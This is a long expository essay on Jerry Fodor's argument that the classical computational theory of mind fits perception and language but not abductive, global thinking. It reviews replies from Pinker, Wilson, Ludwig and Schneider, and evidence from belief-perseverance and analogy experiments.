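# Is Cognition All Computation? Fodor's Critique and the Use of Computational Models

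## The computational theory of mind and the part of it Fodor doubted

The computational theory of mind (CTM) is the claim that the mind is literally a computing system and that thinking is a kind of computation. Its prehistory goes back to the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes speculated that a suitably organised mechanism could perform the simple operations that make up thinking. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that networks of neurons compute. Hilary Putnam brought the theory into philosophy in the 1960s, and his former student Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave it the form that most later writers defend or attack. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) still ranks it as the main paradigm in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy and neuroscience. He describes it as a cluster of positions and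 leaves open whether it covers all, some or none of our mental capacities.

Fodor had defended the computational theory of mind (CTM) since the 1970s, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that it suits perception and language processing and probably fails for the thinking by which people decide what to believe and do. He was discussing the classical version of the theory, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of mental symbols according to rules. Here, "CTM" without qualification refers to that version.

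### Sentences in the head

Everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to beliefs and desires. Fodor (2006), in *How the mind works*, gives the example of a driver who puts petrol in the tank because she believes the car will otherwise stop and does not want it to. Any theory of mind has to account for the fact that her belief is about something (the car) and makes something happen (she pulls into the petrol station).

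Fodor accounted for both with mental representations, which are inner states that stand for something, as sentences do. On his account, a person believes that whales are mammals when they have a representation in their head that means that whales are mammals, and it functions as a belief by serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action. Philosophers sometimes say that this representation is in the person's "belief box". Someone who only hopes that whales are mammals has the same representation in a different box.

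Fodor thought that these representations form a language, the language of thought, or Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences whose meaning depends on the words and their arrangement. His main evidence was two facts about what people can think. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts consist of the same three words in a different order. There also seems to be no longest thought, since a thinker can always add another clause, and a finite vocabulary with rules of combination explains that too. Fodor never retreated from this part of the theory, and in the 2000 book he rated it close to "an unmitigated success".

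According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor restricted his claim to beliefs that play an active part in some mental process. You probably believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but if you have never considered the matter, his claim does not require a sentence to that effect in your head. He also did not require the rules of thinking to be written in Mentalese. Dennett objected that a chess program can behave as though it "thinks it should get its queen out early" when no such sentence occurs anywhere inside it. Fodor replied that a system has to represent the things it reasons about, such as positions on the board, but may follow a rule simply because of the way it works.

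### Reasoning by form alone

A symbol has both a meaning and a syntax. Its syntax consists of the features that depend on its parts and their arrangement, regardless of what it means. According to the computational theory of mind (CTM), mental processes respond only to syntax. An obvious objection is that a process that does not respond to meaning could not count as reasoning. Logic provides an answer, as a small example shows.

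The rule called modus ponens says: from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q". Suppose that a thinker's belief box holds two sentences, adapted here from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*:

- IF JOHN RAN THEN MARY SWAM
- JOHN RAN

Now imagine a mechanism with no information about John, Mary, running or swimming. It looks for a sentence that begins with the mark IF and has the mark THEN further along. It compares the string between the two marks, character by character, with each of the other sentences in the box. When it finds an exact match, it copies the string after THEN into the box as a new sentence. The box now contains MARY SWAM. Given IF #& THEN @% and #&, the mechanism would have added @% in the same way.

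This never leads from truth to falsehood. In elementary logic, an if-then sentence is true just when its first part is false or its second part is true. Suppose both sentences in the box are true. Then JOHN RAN is true, so the first part of the if-then sentence is not false. Its second part must therefore be true, which means that Mary swam. The argument works whatever the two strings mean, provided that IF and THEN keep their meaning.

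Following formal rules does not guarantee this by itself. A mechanism could follow the rule "from IF P THEN Q and Q, write P", which also makes no use of meaning. It would then write JOHN RAN when Mary swam but John did not run. Modern logicians discovered that large areas of reasoning have formal rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

The remaining question is whether a physical thing could follow such rules. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised device, now called a Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each of which can hold one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner rests on one cell at a time and can be in any of a finite number of internal states. At each step the scanner writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell to the left or right, and its state may change. A fixed table determines what happens, based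 only on the symbol in the current cell and the current state. To match two strings, as modus ponens requires, the machine moves back and forth along the tape and checks one letter at a time. No step requires understanding. Turing argued that a machine of this kind can carry out any step-by-step symbolic procedure that a human being can, and later writers have almost universally agreed.

Classical computation generalises this picture. It is the step-by-step manipulation of structured symbols by rules that respond only to the symbols' form. Defenders of the classical theory do not suppose that the brain contains a tape, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, they can give the mind a finite memory, direct access to stored items, many simultaneous operations, and some randomness. But it mattered a great deal to Fodor that each step of Turing's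 machine depends on what is in the present cell and on nothing further away. Georges Rey, in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018), calls computation in Turing's sense "a fundamentally local affair" and traces Fodor's later doubts to this locality.

### Why the theory was attractive

Philosophers had long struggled to see how the same process could be both physical and rational. A physical process is governed by causes, but reasoning must also meet standards, such as that a conclusion should follow from its premises. If a mechanism in the head had to understand its symbols before it could handle them properly, it would in effect be a small interpreter, and the same problem would arise for that interpreter.

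CTM removes the interpreter in two steps. Logic shows that formal rules can keep track of meaning, and Turing's work shows that a mechanism can follow formal rules. Together they describe a physical system whose states cause one another in ways that fit their meanings. Fodor thought the most important fact about minds was that thinking so often leads from true thoughts to other true thoughts, and CTM was the first mechanical account of how that might happen. He wrote that it "really is a lovely idea" in the same book that set out its limits.

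An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory treats the argument as a compatibility proof, which shows that reasoning could be a physical process but is in itself weak evidence that human reasoning works this way. Fodor gave a further argument for that conclusion in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He went through the psychology of perception, decision-making and language, and maintained that the only workable theories in each field assumed computation over mental symbols. The claim that this approach was "the only game in town" was fair in 1975 but became weaker after the 1980s, when networks of simple neuron-like units became a serious rival.

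There is also a serious objection that applies even where the theory works best, in cases such as modus ponens. If only the form of a symbol has causal effects, then its meaning appears to have none. Yet where I walk seems to depend on whether my intention concerns the grocery store or the post office. Fodor spent much effort on this problem, and many philosophers found his solution unsatisfactory. Some of them hold that mental computation responds to meaning as well as form. Fodor's own doubts were about whether the theory extends to other cases at all.

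### Modules

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two horizontal lines are the same length, but one has arrowheads at its ends pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards, towards the line. The second line looks longer. It still looks longer to people who have measured the lines and know they are equal, which is what interested Fodor.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) Fodor took this as a sign of how the mind is organised. The viewer knows that the lines are equal, but the processes that produce the appearance cannot use that knowledge. Fodor called this informational encapsulation. A system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind, and a specialised mental system of this sort is a module. His other main example was the system that works out the grammar of a heard sentence, which on his account uses only information about the sounds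 and a stored grammar of the language.

Fodor listed nine marks of a module, of which encapsulation was the most important. Modules are also fast. People can repeat speech as they hear it with a lag of about a quarter of a second, and in one experiment that Fodor cited, viewers matched pictures to descriptions with 96 per cent accuracy after seeing each picture for 167 milliseconds. Modules are also automatic, so people cannot choose to hear their own language as mere noise.

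Psychologists have contested the evidence. *Modularity of Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised 2025) reviews the main findings. Adults in some non-Western societies, among them hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, so whatever produces it is not the same in everyone. This is evidence against the idea that the visual system is fixed at birth, but not against encapsulation, because a lifetime's visual surroundings may shape a system that a newly acquired belief cannot affect. Findings about speech are harder to reconcile with encapsulation. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange, so context does seem to affect what people hear. Fodor's picture of perception is therefore open to challenge, though his argument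 about the limits of CTM mostly concerns what lies beyond perception.

The computational theory suits modules well because an encapsulated system works from a limited set of premises, fixed in advance. A mechanism that proceeds one local step at a time can get through a set that size.

### Central systems and abduction

Perception and language pass their results to other processes, which determine what we believe and do. Fodor called these the central systems and argued that they are not modules. They typically use abduction, or inference to the best explanation of what one knows. *A defining light in the darkness of the mind*, a Times Higher Education review of Fodor's 2000 book, offers "common sense" and "flexibility" as plainer names for what he had in mind.

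Suppose you come home and find water on the kitchen floor. The dishwasher is old, but you did not run it today. It rained this morning, but the window is shut. Then you remember that last week, while talking about something else, the woman upstairs complained that her plumber had not turned up. You conclude that her pipe is leaking.

This differs from modus ponens in several ways. The conclusion could be false even if everything you remembered is true, since the water might have come from a burst pipe of your own. The form of the sentence THERE IS WATER ON THE FLOOR does not lead to the neighbour's plumbing. And the deciding fact came from a conversation about something else. If someone had asked you that morning to list everything that could bear on a wet kitchen floor, you probably wouldn't have included it.

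Abduction and vision both reach uncertain conclusions, since the light on the retina never fully settles what objects are in a room. They differ in the premises they can use. If Fodor is right, vision uses a restricted set, whereas a person deciding what to believe may draw on anything she knows, and may prefer one explanation because it fits better with her beliefs as a whole. Fodor called such reasoning "isotropic" in the first respect and "Quinean" in the second. A system that can reason this way is by definition not encapsulated. By 1983 he had already concluded that such systems are bad subjects for computational models, at least for the kind that cognitive scientists were used to building.

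### What Fodor said in 2000, and to whom

On the first page of *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor calls the computational theory of mind (CTM) "by far the best theory of cognition that we've got". He says it had never occurred to him that anyone could think it "a very large part of the truth", let alone nearly the whole story about how the mind works. He adds that his earlier books generally included a section saying that it is not.

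Two books changed Fodor's mind about his readers, *How the Mind Works* by the psychologist Steven Pinker and *Evolution in Mind* by Henry Plotkin. He reviewed them for the *London Review of Books* in January 1998, in *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism*. Both books combine CTM with two further ideas: that much of the mind's structure is innate, and that natural selection explains how it came to be there. Fodor called the combination the New Synthesis. He accepted innateness, and called himself a fanatic about it. But he objected that the case for the evolutionary part was weak, and that the linguist Noam Chomsky, the best-known champion of innate knowledge, did without most of it. He also could not understand why the books, Pinker's especially, were so cheerful when decades of work had explained so little about the higher mental processes. His deeper complaint was that the New Synthesis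 needs a mind made up mostly of modules, because the computational theory is likely to hold mainly for modules, and that there is good reason to think the mind is not like that.

Rey notes that many people did not expect the theory's best-known advocate to argue for its limits. Yet Fodor's published view was consistent. The last chapter of *The Language of Thought* already held that the computational model is implausible for open-ended thinking, and his 1983 book repeated the point at length. But he had also told his colleagues that the theory was the only game in town, so they could reasonably take him to mean that it covered all of cognition.

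In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Pinker replies that Fodor attacked a claim he never made. Pinker's own claim is that the mind is a system of organs of computation shaped by natural selection, not that it has the architecture of a Turing machine. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refuting the classical theory refutes every computational theory. But it does not answer Fodor's worry about abduction until someone explains what the other kind of computation is and how it would handle cases like the neighbour's plumber.

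### Three claims that are easily confused

Much of the argument over Fodor's book goes astray because people use "the mind is computational" for three different claims:

- Some mental processes are classical computation.
- All mental processes are classical computation.
- Computational models, meaning programs or sets of equations that reproduce or predict a phenomenon, are useful to psychology.

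Fodor accepted that some mental processes are classical computation, and his standard examples were perception and language processing. He denied that all mental processes are, and gave abduction as his reason.

Whether computational models of the mind are useful is a separate question from whether all cognition, or any of it, is computation. Meteorologists predict storms with computer models, and nobody concludes that a storm follows an algorithm. Similarly, a program might predict how people weigh evidence or recall a list of words even if no part of the mind were a computer. Conversely, the mind could be entirely a classical computer, with programs so complicated or so well hidden that nobody could build a model of much help. People nonetheless treat the success of computational modelling in psychology and neuroscience as one of the standard reasons for believing CTM. As the weather example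 shows, that inference needs a further premise, that the models succeed because the mind itself computes.

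## Whether belief depends on everything else we believe

Fodor had two arguments that the computational theory cannot cover ordinary thinking. The globality argument concerns features that a belief has only in relation to many others. The other concerns how much computation it takes to find the relevant beliefs among all those a person holds. Both assume that when people decide what to believe, anything else they believe may matter. If ordinary thinking is less global than that, both arguments are weaker, whatever the limits of computation are.

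### Isotropic and Quinean

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor divided the premise into two properties. One is isotropy. A way of forming beliefs is isotropic if any belief a person holds may turn out to be relevant to any other. The neighbour's remark about her plumber was relevant to the wet kitchen floor, though nothing had marked it beforehand as evidence about floors. Fodor's example was that botany might constrain astronomy, if someone could think of a way to connect them. Pinker gives a longer chain. A definition of art may depend on whether every human culture has had art, which may depend on how old art is, which may depend on the radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. A correction to the physics of radioactive decay could therefore change someone's idea of art.

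The second property is named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. A way of arriving at beliefs is Quinean if the support for each belief is "sensitive to properties of the entire belief system" (Fodor, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Fodor's main examples of such properties were simplicity and conservatism. Other things being equal, we prefer the explanation that adds the fewest new assumptions (simplicity) and the one that makes us give up the least of what we already believe (conservatism). We cannot tell from a new belief alone how much it would disturb our existing beliefs.

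A process can be isotropic without being Quinean. For example, a clerk might be free to open any file in an archive but always settle a question using the single file that answers it. The clerk's work is isotropic because any file could be relevant, but it is not Quinean because no feature of the archive as a whole affects the answer.

Fodor also qualified the claim in his 2008 restatement, where he held that any of a person's beliefs is relevant "in principle" to accepting or rejecting a new one. This can be true even if people don't consult all their beliefs every time. Much of the dispute is about whether Fodor's critics are attacking this modest claim or a stronger one.

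### The analogy with science

Fodor argued that thinking has these properties by analogy with science. Both science and everyday thought reach conclusions that the evidence does not guarantee. Philosophers had studied for decades how evidence supports a scientific theory, whereas psychologists knew little about how one person weighs evidence, so he used science as a guide to everyday thought.

Scientific confirmation does look isotropic and Quinean. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson calculated how long the Earth had taken to cool, and his figure became a serious objection to Darwin's theory of evolution because it seemed to leave too little time. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Adding a planet changed their beliefs only slightly, while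 giving up Newton's laws would have upset nearly all of them.

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, described scientific discovery as ordinary higher thought "writ large" and called both deeply mysterious. He also argued that perception has to be quick, because avoiding predators matters more than being right, and that a quick system does well to ignore most of what the animal knows. But a quick look does not reveal the deep regularities of the world, and a creature that also has a slower, better-informed system can correct what it perceives. This is a good reason to expect some part of the mind to have wide access to what we know, though it does not settle how wide that access is.

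Fodor contrasted perception with thought and concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it. He called this, partly as a joke, his First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science, but it summed up his view that computational theories had succeeded for vision and grammar but not for thinking. He did not mean that success was impossible. In a reply to Daniel Dennett, quoted in Robert Wilson's *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* (2004), he said that some problems cannot be solved "because key ideas are missing".

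Wilson, a philosopher who grew up on Fodor's early work, found the argument strangely detached from psychology. Fodor had taught Wilson's generation to take experiments seriously, but his case for global thinking relied on a comparison with science, not on research into how people reason, solve problems or make decisions. Wilson complains that the 2000 book cites almost nothing from the intervening years for or against the First Law. The complaint is fair, so much of Fodor's case depends on the comparison.

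### One head or thousands

Pinker thinks the comparison between scientific and common-sense inference fails. He points out that thousands of people make a scientific inference together over centuries, using mathematics and instruments, pooling their results in journals, and throwing out mistakes through experiment and criticism. Historians later leave out most of the false starts, such as phlogiston and cold fusion. A common-sense inference takes place in one brain in a few seconds, and psychologists observe it with all its errors. Pinker doubts that a typical person, working alone and unprompted, would discover that metals need not be solid, which was one of Fodor's examples.

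Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, makes the same objection from a position friendlier to Fodor's concerns. He says science is public, relies on books, written records and diagrams, and changes over months, years or centuries, while individual thought is private, often has no outside support, and takes seconds or minutes. This difference leaves less to explain, but Carruthers does not think it removes the difficulty. People still combine ideas from unrelated subjects (he imagines someone thinking about thoughts, then horses, then a landslide, and wondering how one led to another), come up with new ideas, and infer the best explanation.

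Fodor anticipated the objection. In the 2000 book, an imagined critic says that psychology is not "philosophy of science writ small", which almost exactly reverses Fodor's own phrase from 1985. Fodor replied in a single sentence that he found it "wildly implausible" that human minds had come to be organised very differently as recently as the rise of modern science.

Pinker calls this argument a non sequitur, and as it stands he is right. Everyone can agree that people in 1500 had the same kind of minds as people in 1700, but it does not follow that any of those minds had the powers of the scientific community. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily do it on paper, and the invention of paper did not change the structure of anyone's mind. Similarly, a community with libraries could take account of distant evidence even if each member worked on a narrow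 question with a few facts.

Fodor needed a further premise, that some of the global steps in science happen inside individual heads. This premise has some support. A journal can publish two facts, but some person has to see that one bears on the other. In October 1838 Darwin read Malthus's essay on human population, for amusement as he later recalled, and saw in it a mechanism for the origin of species. His case shows that a single mind can make connections of the kind that isotropy requires. But Darwin had by then been collecting facts on the question for fifteen months, and he took another twenty years to publish. His case gives no reason to think that minds make such connections quickly or reliably, or that he weighed his idea against everything he believed.

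Pinker also argues that people's judgements are often unreliable. Fodor had discussed a man deciding whether to invest in potato futures on the advice of someone called Jones, and argued that how far to trust Jones depends in all sorts of ways on what else the man believes. Pinker replies that real investors are not so careful. They follow a brother-in-law, a confident stranger on the telephone or a glossy brochure, as one would expect of people who use heuristics, rules of thumb that look at a few cues and often go wrong. He is surely right about investors, but a poor judgement can still draw on anything a person believes. An investor who follows his brother-in-law is relying on something other than facts about potatoes. Pinker's example therefore counts against the idea that people weigh all their evidence well, but it does not show that a fixed boundary limits the evidence they can use.

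### Norms and tendencies

Wilson raises a different objection, which would hold even if individuals did science on their own. Fodor treats simplicity and conservatism as part of being rational. Wilson argues that this has no bearing on whether thinking is global, because a norm of preferring simple theories is no evidence that people follow it. On standard accounts of rationality, people should find the best option overall, but with limited time and memory they can at most come near it. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough.

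A method can be right most of the time in ordinary conditions without responding to the properties that an ideal reasoner would consider. Someone who assumes that the bus will come when it came yesterday will usually be right, without comparing the simplicity of different possible timetables. So a defender of Fodor could not show that people meet the norms fairly well just by pointing out how often people's beliefs are true.

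Wilson allows that Fodor could make a better argument, since people do judge some theories simpler than others and tend to keep the beliefs they have. But he argues that these are products of thinking, and a process need not share the features of what it produces. We can't infer how each change in belief takes place from the fact that a person's beliefs as a whole change slowly.

Conservatism illustrates this. Suppose a thinker keeps each belief until something directly contradicts it, and then changes only that belief. The whole body of beliefs will be very stable, and an observer would see a conservative system, even though every step is local and the thinker never measured how much any change would disturb the whole.

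Simplicity is harder to account for. Choosing the simpler of two explanations seems to involve comparing them. Someone who explains a wet kitchen floor by one leaking pipe rather than two unrelated leaks has in some way registered that one is fewer than two. But this comparison involves only the two explanations, not the thinker's views on history, so it depends on more than one belief and far fewer than all of them. Wilson also complains that Fodor never makes clear what a "global effect" is. Much of thinking is obviously global if the word means depending on more than one belief, but neither the analogy with science nor the norms of rationality has shown that any thinking depends on the whole system of beliefs.

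### What happens when a belief changes

Psychologists have tested the premise more directly in many experiments. If a person's beliefs formed one connected system that responded to its overall state, removing the grounds for one belief should weaken that belief and any others that rested on the same grounds.

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick out the genuine note in each pair. They told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 10 right. The experimenters then explained that the scores were invented and had nothing to do with the students' answers. The students given high scores still rated themselves as better at the task than those given low scores did.

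*Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, reports a related experiment. Students read about two firefighters whose records suggested either that people who take risks make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. After learning that the records were fictitious, each group still tended to believe what the records it had read suggested. The belief persisted more in students who had written an explanation of why it should be true.

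Psychologists call this belief perseverance. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who discussed these findings in *Change in View* (1986), gives a reason not to treat it as a plain refutation of Fodor. He argued that people rarely keep track of why they came to believe something, and that doing so would clutter their minds. Someone who has forgotten the source of a belief and has no positive reason to doubt it is being conservative in keeping it. The finding is therefore compatible with a general preference for leaving beliefs alone. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the support for each belief reflects the current state of the whole belief system, since the students in these experiments had just heard that the support was gone.

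In Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. When later asked questions such as what caused the explosions, many readers still mentioned the paint and gas, including some who remembered the correction. The effect was weaker when the reports supplied another explanation for the fire, such as evidence of arson. Readers seem to have wanted a coherent account of the fire, and to have preferred a discredited cause to a gap in the story. This is something like the sensitivity to good explanation that Fodor had in mind, but within a single story of a dozen sentences.

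Such effects vary in size, and the average is small. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had some influence after correction, with a correlation of about 0.05. People usually revise a belief when someone corrects it. The studies provide less evidence about how far the revision spreads, because most of their questions concern matters close to the original claim.

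Isotropy needs a different test, in which the useful belief comes from a distant subject. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak devised one in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one student in ten thinks of this unaided. Other students first read a story about a general who cannot send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he divides it into small groups that arrive by different roads at once. In this and later experiments, only about three in ten of the students who read the story solved the medical problem. When the experimenter hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters did.

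Most students, then, failed to apply the decisive idea, though they had stored it in memory only minutes earlier. This counts against the view that the mind brings everything it knows to bear on a problem. But most people who were told that the general's story was relevant could use it at once, whereas knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal does not help anyone see them as equal. The students had failed to notice that the story was relevant, but what they knew of military history was still available for reasoning about medicine.

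### Beliefs in fragments

Some philosophers conclude that a person does not have a single system of beliefs. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis suggested that his beliefs were broken into fragments, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions but never all at once. When he put the three beliefs together, he immediately decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

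Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum defend a general version of this in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), a survey of evidence from cognitive science. They propose that the mind stores beliefs in many separate structures, and argue against the picture of one unified web, which people find attractive because it seems to explain how flexible thinking is. If so, a person can hold contradictory beliefs for years without strain, as Lewis did, as long as nothing activates them together.

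Fragments are not modules in Fodor's sense, because Lewis could bring his three beliefs together, and once he had, they affected one another in the ordinary way. A defender of Fodor could add that a failure to connect two beliefs shows only that the mind is imperfect, whereas a single success, such as the plumber's remark, shows that it can make the connection. This is a good defence of isotropy, the claim that any belief may bear on any other, but it gives much less support to the Quinean claim. If Lewis's beliefs about one small town were inconsistent, then no process was checking them against his beliefs as a whole.

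### How much of the premise survives

The evidence supports a modest form of isotropy, in which people can use almost any belief to settle almost any question once something brings the two together. No fixed boundary between subjects prevents this. A system that could not use remarks about plumbers could not have solved the kitchen floor puzzle. Because people often miss relevant beliefs, a theory of thinking need not explain how they always find them, only how they find them as often as they do.

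These experiments give less support to the Quinean claim. None of them shows people weighing a belief against everything else they believe, and several show people failing to adjust closely related beliefs. They do show that people care whether a small group of beliefs together makes a good explanation. The defensible premise is that a belief's standing depends on a limited group of other beliefs, and that nobody can say in advance which beliefs the group will include.

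This change weakens Fodor's argument about simplicity more than his argument about search. The search problem remains nearly as serious, because the members of the cluster may come from anywhere among a person's beliefs. The simplicity problem also remains, since examining a belief alone still doesn't show how much it contributes to the simplicity of the cluster. But taking in a cluster at one time is a far smaller task for a computer than taking in everything a person believes.

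## The argument from simplicity

How much a belief complicates a plan depends on the plan as well as the belief. In the second chapter of *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor used this fact to argue against the computational theory of mind as an account of thinking in general. In his example, you are planning a trip to Chicago and hear that there will be no wind tomorrow. If you meant to sail, the news complicates your plan, because you now have to wait, find an engine or travel some other way. If you meant to drive, it makes no difference. Yet the sentence in your head, NO WIND TOMORROW, has the same syntax in both cases. According to the theory, mental processes respond only to syntax. Fodor asked how they could then be sensitive to a thought's effect on a plan's complexity, which varies from plan to plan.

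Fodor had made a weaker version of the point in his 1998 review of Pinker and Plotkin. In a passage quoted in Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, he listed relevance, strength, simplicity and centrality as properties of whole belief systems and saw "no reason at all to suppose" that such properties are syntactic. This left open that somebody might find a reason. In 2000 he argued that simplicity could not be syntactic. If he was right, no further research could make CTM a complete theory of thinking.

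### Why syntax must stay the same

"Syntax" here covers more than grammar. DOG and TREE are both nouns, so grammar alone would not distinguish a thought about dogs from a thought about trees. *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) therefore counts as syntactic both a mental word's grammatical category and whatever makes it the particular word it is. On this definition, CICERO and TULLY are different symbols, although both name the same Roman.

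Fodor compared the syntax of a sentence to the spelling of a word, which a reader can see without looking at the words around it. *Fodor Encapsulated* (Collins, 2001), a sympathetic review of the 2000 book, uses a vending machine to explain why this matters. When you put in a fifty-pence piece, its size, shape and density cause a can of Coke to come out. Its value does not, because that depends on the state and its institutions, which the machine has no access to. A worthless disc of the same size and weight would work equally well. On CTM, a mental symbol is like the coin, and its effect on the simplicity of a plan is like the coin's value.

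Collins admits that he treats facts outside the machine and facts elsewhere in the same mind as alike, but thinks the difference does not matter here. It does matter, because a mind contains its other beliefs, whereas a vending machine has no access to the Royal Mint.

A defender of CTM might reply that a symbol's syntax varies with the plan it belongs to, so that NO WIND TOMORROW is one syntactic item in a sailing plan and another in a driving plan. Ludwig and Schneider reject Fodor's conclusion, but they agree with him that this move would ruin the theory. Psychologists want general laws about what difference a given thought makes, whoever has it and whatever else that person believes, and the theory could no longer state them. If the thought stays the same while its syntax changes from plan to plan, no generalisation about syntax will describe the thought's effects. If the thought changes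 along with its syntax, a sailor and a driver who hear the same forecast do not come to share a thought, and a sailor who decides to drive instead no longer has the thought that made him do so.

### The argument step by step

Fodor used "theory" to cover plans as well as sets of beliefs about the world. With that usage, Ludwig and Schneider reconstruct the argument in ten steps, which run as follows in slightly plainer words:

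1. A belief can make a theory more complex or simpler.
2. The complexity of a theory makes a difference to thinking.
3. So what a belief contributes to the complexity of a theory makes a difference to thinking (from 1 and 2).
4. By definition, the simplicity of a belief is whatever determines, for any theory you add it to, how much it complicates or simplifies that theory.
5. So the simplicity of a belief makes a difference to thinking (from 3 and 4).
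6. If CTM is true, the simplicity of a belief must be the same in every context.
7. If the simplicity of a belief is the same in every context, the belief must always add the same amount to the complexity of a theory, or always take away the same amount.
8. If it always adds or takes away the same amount, it cannot make a small difference to one theory and a large difference to another.
9. But the same belief can make a small difference to one theory and a large difference to another.
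10. So CTM is false.

The trip to Chicago is an example of step 9. Step 6 holds because, on CTM, anything about a belief that affects thinking must depend on the belief's syntax, and its syntax does not vary. Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2, and step 8 only defines "the same amount". The remaining claim is that an unvarying feature must have an unvarying effect. Fodor gave no separate argument for it and seems to have found it obvious.

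The argument's ten steps include no reports of experiments or of programs that failed, so Ludwig and Schneider call it an armchair argument. They evaluate it as an attempt to show that CTM could not be the whole truth. Fodor sometimes described his project differently. In his 2005 reply to Pinker, he wrote that the book diagnosed "a pattern of failures" in cognitive science. Such a pattern would be evidence against CTM even if the ten-step argument were invalid, but a later success could outweigh it.

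### Two versions of CTM

Fodor distinguished a strict version of CTM from a minimal one. On the strict version, E(CTM), only a representation's essential properties determine its causal role in the mind. These are the properties it has through its own parts and their arrangement, wherever it occurs. On the minimal version, M(CTM), a representation's role depends on "some syntactic fact or other", which may include its relations to other representations.

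For example, NO WIND TOMORROW might share the word WIND with another sentence in the same plan. This relational fact is syntactic because it concerns only the shapes of symbols, but nobody could discover it by examining NO WIND TOMORROW alone. It also changes when the plan changes. M(CTM) therefore allows for the difference between the sailor and the driver. Fodor aimed his argument at E(CTM).

Fodor did not think M(CTM) rescued the classical theory. He held that classical computations operate on the internal structure of representations and not on their relations to one another, so anyone who retreats to M(CTM) has given up the idea that the mind is built like Turing's machine. Ludwig and Schneider accept this and try to defend E(CTM) itself against the argument.

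### Odd and even texts

Fodor himself drew the distinction that causes him the most trouble, between a sentence's syntactic properties and the effect of adding the sentence to a text. In an example he credited to Paolo Casalegno, a text is "globally odd" if it contains an odd number of words and "globally even" if it contains an even number. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" makes a text of 100 words odd and a text of 101 words even. Fodor explained that the sentence contributes the same thing to both texts, namely three words. Having three words is a syntactic property that the sentence never loses, and only the result of adding those words depends on the text.

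Fodor denied that simplicity works the same way. He wrote that a representation contributes the same syntactic structure to every context, whereas a thought does not contribute the same degree of complexity to every theory. But this compares what a sentence brings to a text with the result of adding a thought to a theory. "John loves Mary" brings the same three words to every text, but whether the text ends up with an odd or even number of words depends on the text. Likewise, NO WIND TOMORROW brings the same structure to every plan, but how much complexity it adds depends on the plan.

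A small program shows how the result could vary in Fodor's own example. Suppose the sailor's plan contains two sentences:

- SAIL TO CHICAGO TOMORROW
- SAIL NEEDS WIND

The driver's plan contains DRIVE TO CHICAGO TOMORROW and DRIVE NEEDS PETROL. Suppose the program has one rule. When a new sentence has the form NO X TOMORROW, the program looks for a sentence ending in NEEDS X, and if the word before NEEDS also begins a sentence ending in TOMORROW, it adds one to a count of obstacles. Adding NO WIND TOMORROW to the sailor's plan raises the count by one, while adding it to the driver's plan leaves the count at zero. The program only compares strings of characters, and the new sentence has the same characters in both cases.

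Pinker replies to the sailing example in the same way, saying that even the stupidest reasoning system would test for wind before sailing but not before driving. This is a fair answer to the example but a weaker answer to Fodor's general worry, because the programmer already knew that sailing depends on the wind and wrote this down where the program would look. Nobody had written down that an upstairs neighbour's plumber might matter to a wet kitchen floor. That difficulty, however, concerns finding the relevant beliefs. The argument from simplicity was supposed to show that a computer would fail even when given the relevant beliefs, and the program shows that it need not.

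### A gram of mass

Ludwig and Schneider use the distinction between a contribution and its result to argue that a feature that stays the same can have different effects. A gram added to the Moon hardly changes its size, but the same gram added to a star about to collapse under its own weight may make it collapse, changing its size enormously. They add that a falling tree usually has no effect on distant weather but could have a large one in the right conditions.

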